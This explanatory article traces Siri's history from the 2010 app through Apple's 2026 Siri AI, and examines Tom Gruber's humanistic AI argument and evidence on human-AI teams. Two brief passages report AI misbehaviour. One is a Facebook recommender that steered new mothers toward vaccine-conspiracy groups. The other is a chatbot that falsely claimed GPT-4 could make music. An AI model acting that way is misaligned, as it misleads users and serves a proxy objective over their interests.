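The founders called Siri a "do engine" because people would use it to get things done, rather than to find web pages as they did with a search engine. A user could say "I'm drunk take me home", and the app would send a car. At its release, Siri could use 42 web services to buy tickets, reserve tables and call taxis. The founders imagined that it might eventually work with any web service that had a suitable interface.

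In 2013 the three founders recorded an interview with the Computer History Museum in California. Apple was still developing Siri, so they agreed on the condition that the museum keep the interview private until they approved its release. The museum published it more than a decade later. Weber, who conducted the interview alongside the museum's then chief executive, writes in *Secrets of Siri* that the founders saw Siri as a new way of using the online world, with a business model to match. In the interview Gruber compared joining all the parts to assembling a 747.

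The company planned to earn commissions. A hotel that advertises on a search engine pays for the chance that someone who sees the advertisement will book a room. If Siri made the booking itself, the hotel could pay much more, because it would be paying for a completed sale. The plan also gave the company a reason to have Siri finish the task rather than return a list of links. The risk was that Siri would favor the businesses that paid most, although an assistant that did this openly would soon lose its users' trust.

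The company never tested the plan at scale. The app was free, and Cheyer now says he deliberately avoided early revenue at his start-ups. He thinks investors and buyers value a company with sales at some multiple of those sales, and that a company without sales can be worth more. He adds that a free app was easier for Apple to shut down.

### Release and sale

The founders intended Siri to run on other phones as well as Apple's. In June 2009 Gruber told Vator (2009) that the iPhone was just a "beachhead" and that versions for the Palm Pre and BlackBerry would follow. According to HuffPost, Verizon agreed that fall to make Siri a standard app on its Android phones the following year.

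The app came out on 4 February 2010, for the iPhone 3GS only. About three weeks later Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, called Kittlaus, and the founders soon spent three hours at his house. Gruber remembers Jobs saying that with Siri "you won't have to tap and type all the time anymore". Cheyer recalls the founders replying that they were not interested if Siri was going to be "a feature hidden away". News of Apple's purchase emerged on 28 April, Xconomy reported. Apple canceled the Verizon deal and kept Siri for its own devices.

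Apple did not disclose what it paid for Siri. Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *The day Steve Jobs phoned Siri*, put the price at $200 million, while HuffPost reported a range of $150 million to $250 million. Cheyer has since said that Siri and two of his later companies each sold for around $200 million, so that figure is fairly reliable.

Apple introduced its own version of Siri with the iPhone 4S on 4 October 2011 (Dormehl, 2026, *Today in Apple history*). It could speak its answers, which the app had only displayed as text. It worked in several languages and could use about a dozen of Apple's own tools, for example to schedule a meeting or reply to an email. It also had to work for millions of people.

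Apple also disconnected Siri from most of its outside services, and iPhone users could not reserve a restaurant table through Siri again until 2012. People in the industry told HuffPost that Apple's size was part of the reason, because a partnership with Apple involved much higher stakes and many more lawyers than a start-up's simple agreement with a review site. Gary Morgenthaler, one of Siri's first investors, said that it was "disappointing" how slowly the original vision had reached the market.

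### Gruber's years at Apple

Kittlaus left Apple in 2011 and Cheyer in 2012. They later founded another assistant company, Viv Labs, with Chris Brigham, and sold it to Samsung in 2016. Gruber stayed for several more years and led Siri's Advanced Development Group.

Little about that group is public. According to Gruber's website, it "developed new capabilities to bring intelligence to the interface" for current and future products, but the site names none of them. In 2016, Apple allowed him to speak to the journalist Steven Levy for an article on machine learning at the company. Gruber was one of five Apple managers who spent most of a day with Levy, according to MacStories' *Inside Your iPhone's Brain*.

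Levy's article described a change in how Siri recognized speech. Early reviews of Siri had been enthusiastic, but users grew impatient as it misunderstood their commands. According to 9to5Mac's *Steven Levy goes in-depth with Apple execs on machine learning*, Apple moved speech recognition for US users in 2014 to a neural network, a program that learns patterns from large numbers of examples. iDownloadBlog's *A fascinating look at how artificial intelligence and machine learning work* reports that Siri's error rate fell by half in all languages. Alex Acero, another of the managers, attributed most of the gain to this kind of learning and the way Apple had adapted it to the product.

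In the article, Gruber recalled Jobs telling the team that Siri would go "overnight from a pilot, an app, to a hundred million users", with no test release in between. Those users gave Apple a lot of speech to train the system on. Neither the quotation nor Gruber's job title shows that he or his group built the new speech recognition.

Gruber left Apple in July 2018, the last of the three founders to go. Apple said he was retiring to pursue "personal interests in photography and ocean conservation", according to MacRumors' *Last Siri Co-Founder, Tom Gruber, Retires From Apple*. Apple was reorganizing its work on Siri at the time. Craig Federighi, its head of software, had taken over Siri from Eddy Cue in 2017, and Apple had just put the Siri team under John Giannandrea, whom it had hired from Google. Apple's head of search, Vipul Ved Prakash, also left.

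By then many critics thought Siri had stagnated. MacStories' *Tom Gruber, Co-Founder of Siri, Retires from Apple* said it had fallen behind Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. The criticism is fair about the range of tasks, since the 2010 app could complete bookings that Apple's version could not at launch. It is less fair to the engineering, because Apple had extended Siri to more than 30 countries and greatly improved its speech recognition. According to Gruber's website, Siri handled more than 2 billion requests a week. How much Gruber could influence Apple's choice of features is not publicly known.

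### The rebuilt Siri of 2026

Apple announced a much more capable Siri in 2024 but delayed it the following year, saying it needed more time. Fortune (2025) reported that the delay became so noticeable that Apple stopped promoting the upgrade. In June 2026, eight years after Gruber's departure, Apple presented a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI. Dotson (2026) described it in *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini* as an agent that can understand what is on the screen, use personal information and operate apps. Siri AI began to reach users on 14 September 2026 and uses Google's Gemini models for some features.

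In some respects Siri AI is closer than the original app to the virtual assistant Gruber described in 2009. It can draw on the user's messages, calendar and other apps, so it has far more information about the user than the 2010 app had. When CNN tried a test version, Siri AI found a dentist's appointment in a text message and looked up a band that a friend had recommended, according to *They created Siri before Apple bought it*, a CNN report carried by KSL. Those examples mostly involve finding information on the phone, whereas the 2010 app was built around transactions with outside companies.

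Kittlaus and Cheyer told CNN that Apple was in a good position to bring Siri closer to their "do engine" because of its App Store, the number of people who own its devices and its emphasis on privacy. In the Masters of Scale interview, recorded before the new Siri came out, Cheyer said that the original was "more agentic than any system we have today", meaning better at acting for its user. He argued that ChatGPT could explain how to play a song but could not play it. Cheyer was judging his own product, and his comparison is out of date now that assistants like Siri AI can operate apps.

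His argument about money has held up better. He said a travel company has little reason to welcome an assistant that uses its website without permission and keeps customers from seeing its brand or advertisements. Users also want to choose between Uber and Lyft when they order a car. Siri's commissions would have given the companies a reason to take part, but Apple bought Siri before the founders could find out whether the plan worked.

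## Gruber's public case for humanistic AI

In April 2017, while still at Apple, Gruber gave a talk on what he called humanistic AI at the TED conference in Vancouver. *How AI Can Enhance Our Memory, Work, and Social Lives* (Gruber, 2017) defined it as "artificial intelligence designed to meet human needs by collaborating and augmenting people". He said we should ask "How smart can our machines make us?" instead of how smart we can make our machines.

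The idea behind humanistic AI is much older than the name. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect* at SRI, the institute where Siri later began. He used the phrase to mean making a person better able to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, according to Spokes Wiki's *Augmenting Human Intellect (1962)*. He wanted to redesign the whole combination of a person and their tools, methods and training. John Markoff, a New York Times writer who met Gruber in 2008, recalls in *About Tom Gruber*, on Gruber's website, that he was struck by Gruber's "close connection to the work of Doug Engelbart". Gruber credits Engelbart with teaching him to work from a guiding philosophy, the subject of a 2020 talk, *A Guiding Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneurs and Investors*.

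Gruber's speaking agency, Speakers Associates, says in *Tom Gruber* (2026) that he "originated the concept of Humanistic AI". The label may be his, but he told Business Age that the idea of augmenting human intelligence rather than competing with it had "been around for a while".

### The TED talk

Gruber's first example was his friend Daniel, who is blind and quadriplegic and uses Siri to handle his email, texts and calls without depending on his caregivers. He then described a program that helped a pathologist find cancer, and design software from Autodesk. The Autodesk software generated thousands of designs for a drone's frame, whereas an engineer using ordinary tools produces one at a time. The engineer then chose the design that best met her goals.

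Gruber ended the talk by speculating about an AI that would remember everything its user had read or heard, and everyone they had met, including how to pronounce each person's name and what they last talked about. It could also track food, pills and lost sleep to help people look for the causes of their allergies or chronic illnesses. He thought people with dementia would gain the most. He called the technology inevitable because people already do so much through phones and computers, but would not say when it would arrive.

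Two years later, at a conference in Seoul, he explained how it might work. *What Can AI Do for Humanity?* (Gruber, 2019) describes software that indexes whatever the user sees by name, time, place and topic. A vague request such as "the chicken laser woman on TED" would be enough to find a half-remembered video, because the software searches only the user's own history, which probably contains just one match.

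In the TED talk, Gruber said that users must be able to choose what this memory keeps and recalls, and that it must be very secure. He didn't say who would hold the data. These conditions protect only the user. A record of a friend's family details and conversations is also information about the friend, who may never have agreed to it.

### The argument

Gruber has not set out his case as a formal argument, but his talks contain one:

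1. The people who build AI choose what it is for.
2. The same techniques can assist people or displace them.
3. People and machines together can do better than either alone.
4. So builders should design AI, and judge it, by what it adds to people.

The claim about choice is true of a single design team, but less so of a company whose rivals are cutting costs by replacing staff. In Seoul, Gruber answered this problem with the "double bottom line", in which a company measures its effect on people as well as its profit and rewards employees for both. He argued that this would also attract customers and good engineers. Where it does not, the plan depends on executives willing to earn less.

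He supported the second claim with pairs of examples. Software that monitors people can be used for mass surveillance, or it can detect that an elderly person living alone has stopped eating properly. A chatbot can spread propaganda or remind a patient to take their pills. These are good examples, though they also imply that a tool built to assist people can later displace them.

The third claim is the easiest to test. It also matters most in practice because, if it holds, even an employer who cares only about results has a reason to keep people involved.

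### People and machines together

Gruber's evidence in the TED talk was the cancer program. He said combining it with a pathologist raised accuracy to 99.5% and eliminated 85% of the errors the pathologist would have made alone. The figures come from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016), by Wang, Khosla and colleagues, who entered their program in a contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The contest's test set had 130 slides.

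| | AUC |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.925 |
| Pathologist alone | 0.966 |
| Both combined | 0.995 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues subtracted the AUC from 1 and called the result an error rate, which fell from 3.4% to 0.52%, or by about 85%. This rate is the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, not the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. Gruber repeated the paper's loose wording and added that a lot of cancer "would have otherwise gone untreated", which the study did not measure.

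The pathologist and the program worked separately, and the researchers then merged their judgments. Only one pathologist took part. The combination did well because the two tended to make different mistakes. Gruber said that the human was better at rejecting false alarms and the machine at spotting difficult cases. The paper's results partly support this. The pathologist raised no false alarms when marking tumors, while the program found more tumors than the pathologist only at a setting that allowed over two false alarms per slide.

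The machine also improved quickly. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists a later Harvard and MIT system that scored an AUC of 0.994 on its own, almost the same as the combination Gruber praised. According to *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, the contest ended in November 2016, five months before his talk, and pathologists working under a time limit scored only 0.810. Gruber told his audience that it did not matter whether the person or the machine was better at the task, since that was "changing every day", but it does matter, because a person can add very little to a program that scores 0.994.

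Broader evidence is consistent with this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

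The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

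Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI and asked people to choose among fixed options. The few that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a small gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone, but it could have been due to chance. Generative AI might therefore still have made a better partner. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, reported on 420 papers about generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves, but they had found the same pattern earlier in an almost entirely different set of studies.

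People and machines together can outdo either alone, as they did with the birds, but on average they have not. Gruber partly answered this in Seoul, where he proposed training AI for "joint performance", the result that the person and machine achieve together, so that it learns to do well what the person does badly. Few experiments have tried anything close to this. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but it could not show that the division was the cause.

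Gruber's method is therefore largely untested. Even if it works, it gives an employer less reason to keep people as AI gets better at more parts of a job. The case for augmentation then needs a reason other than performance. Gruber suggested one in *Anxiety and Opportunity for College Graduates of 2025*, a commencement speech he gave in May 2025 at Loyola, his old university. He told students to "optimize your life for human agency", meaning the ability to make choices and take actions that influence one's own life.

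### Helping one person, replacing another

Gruber's work shows how hard it is to separate augmenting people from replacing them, because the same program can augment one person and do another's work. ASK helped physicians put their strategies into a program by taking over part of the knowledge engineer's job. Siri's designers modeled its behavior on a professional assistant's, so it gave ordinary phone users a service that some people had been paid to provide. Even Daniel's independence left his caregivers with less to do, which everyone probably welcomed.

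Gruber told Business Age that machines should automate work that is dangerous or tedious, or that people have no time for, and that the line between human and machine work would move as AI improved. He was blunter on a campus visit. According to the student newspaper The Exponent, he called call-center work miserable and people "pretty bad drivers", and said that when machines are better "we should replace ourselves with machines".

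That view is defensible but hard to reconcile with a philosophy that Gruber defines by its opposition to replacing people. It also leaves out the people who lose the work, who may rely on even a tedious call-center job to pay the rent. In a February 2024 keynote, *AI, Big Data, and Humanity in 2024*, he advised such workers to learn quickly how to do higher-level work with AI. In his talks and interviews, he does not give a rule for deciding when a benefit to one person justifies the loss of another's job.

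### Misaligned objectives

Tom Gruber writes in *A Brief History of Tom*, on his website, that his talks in 2019 and 2020 dealt with "the dangers of misaligned AI", by which he mostly meant social media. In Seoul, he called artificial general intelligence (AI smarter than most people at most things) "a distraction today" because much simpler AI was already exploiting human weaknesses.

Gruber's explanation centered on the objective function, the measure that scores an AI model's output during training. Training adjusts the model to improve the score. A computer has to be able to calculate the objective function, so it is almost always an approximation of what the designers want. On social media, he said, it rewarded time on the site, ad clicks and bringing in other users. It did not count effects on mental health or public debate.

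One of his examples was Facebook's 2017 goal of bringing people closer together. Engineers trained a recommendation system to get more people to join groups, and it succeeded. But when women joined a group for new mothers, the system recommended groups that spread vaccine conspiracy theories. Nobody had intended this, and Facebook later corrected it. Gruber retold the story in *What AI and Big Data Can Do for Humanity* (2020), at a technology festival in Oregon, and said that people were dying in the pandemic because of misinformation on social media.

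Gruber proposed building human benefit into the objective function from the start. He admitted that this would be difficult, since harm to people is much harder to measure than clicks. It may be even harder than he allows. Facebook was already trying to do good when its measure of "meaningful communities" failed, and a measure of well-being could fail in the same way.

Gruber called the kind of AI he wanted "Big Mother", in contrast to George Orwell's Big Brother. It would use what it knows about people's weaknesses to "nudge" them toward health instead of taking advantage of them. It would need the same intimate data and ability to influence behavior as the systems he criticizes, but would differ in whose goals it serves. Gruber says it should help people do what they already want to do, but somebody would also have to decide what counts as healthy.

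### Generative AI since 2023

When ChatGPT and similar programs became popular, Gruber described them as "language savants", brilliant with language but without the other abilities that make a person intelligent. *Humanistic AI*, on his website, dates the phrase to a short speech in early 2023. In the 2024 keynote, he said ChatGPT had listed making music among GPT-4's abilities. He knew this was wrong and asked for evidence, and the program replied that there was none. He concluded that such systems "need supervision", and compared letting one fly an airplane to putting a chimpanzee in the cockpit.

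This was a fair warning about the chatbots of the time, but his claim that they could not reflect or follow evidence to a conclusion has aged badly. Gruber seems to have changed his view. By the 2025 speech, he expected AI to become "a reliable source of specialized knowledge".

His view of AI's effect on jobs also became starker. In 2024 he said that most white-collar work could be automated, but that people should not be afraid, because AI would mainly take over busywork and jobs that nobody had time to do properly. In 2025 he told the graduates that AI could soon automate much of the work that new graduates traditionally do. He said they would instead manage teams of AI agents, and were qualified to do so because they already knew how to do the tasks themselves. That may be true for the class of 2025, but later graduates may have fewer chances to learn the tasks if AI does the entry-level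 work that people used to learn from.

Gruber warned in 2024 that a few companies held a technology that people could easily use to sway elections. He also worried about fraud by programs that impersonate people. He was "bullish" on the European Union's AI regulation, wanted the United States to act as well, and said countries would eventually have to agree on worldwide rules. His main reason was that unprotected language models could help amateurs make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He suggested that developers should not freely release models ten times larger than the open ones then available, since nobody can take a model back once it is public.

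He has said much less about losing control of AI. He told Business Age that fears of something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, were "a real concern" but that present harms were more pressing. In the 2024 keynote he said that artificial general intelligence would be able to do everything people can do, "better and faster", and would change everything. His position on whether people could control such a system is not known. On that question, he said only that augmentation would go well as long as humans still governed and sat on company boards.

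### Companies and commercial interests

Gruber's best-documented policy role, a seat on the board of the Partnership on AI, began before he left Apple. Technology companies set up the Partnership to promote beneficial uses of AI. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, and Fortune (2017) reported that April that Gruber was on the Partnership's board. The role is best treated as a former one, because TEDxBeaconStreet says that he "served" on the board and an older version of his website also uses the past tense, although one biography on the site still lists the position in the present tense.

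His connection to the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of social media, is looser. He said in 2020 that "tech industry insiders like me" advised it, but his website says only that he advocates for it. Much of the social media material in his 2019 talk came from the center, and he called its co-founder Tristan Harris a friend.

Gruber is also co-founder and chief technology officer of LifeScore, a music company. Speakers Associates listed this as a current role in 2026 and named Octopus Ventures as an investor. LifeScore's software assembles short passages by human composers into music that changes with the listener's situation. The carmaker Bentley hired the company to produce a soundtrack that responds to a drive. Gruber said in 2024 that the composers' part was "not automatable right now", again basing the division between human and machine work on what the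 technology could do at the time.

According to Tyson in *Forging Humanistic AI with Tom Gruber, Co-Founder of Siri*, Gruber has been chief AI strategy officer at Sherpa.ai. He worked there on federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners. This could help with the privacy problem that his memory proposal left open. The agency's 2026 biography does not mention the job, so he may no longer hold it.

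Most of his other work is advice to start-ups, through a consultancy that is itself called Humanistic AI, as he says in Endava's *How Can We Ethically Use Data to Put AI to Good Work*. Tom Gruber's website names four of the companies:

- Cognixion makes a headset that reads brain signals to help people who cannot speak.
- Mindstrong developed software to predict mental illness from the way a person taps and scrolls on a phone.
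- TRU LUV makes game-like apps about self-care.
- Migraine.ai predicts migraines.

In his 2019 and 2020 talks, Gruber presented all four as good examples of humanistic AI but, according to the transcripts, did not mention advising any of them. He may not yet have been advising them, and he said in the Business Age interview that he advised a company like Cognixion. He also offered little evidence. For Mindstrong, he told the story of one patient who went into the hospital before a breakdown, and said that the software predicted such episodes "very accurately", but gave no error rates.

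Gruber also sells humanistic AI. Speakers Associates markets it to company boards as a way to test whether their AI plans are augmenting employees or "hollowing them out". His interest in helping people through AI predates this business and goes back to SpeakEasy, his communication aid of the early 1980s. But he has a financial stake in the idea's popularity, and his praise for companies he advises is weak evidence that their products work.
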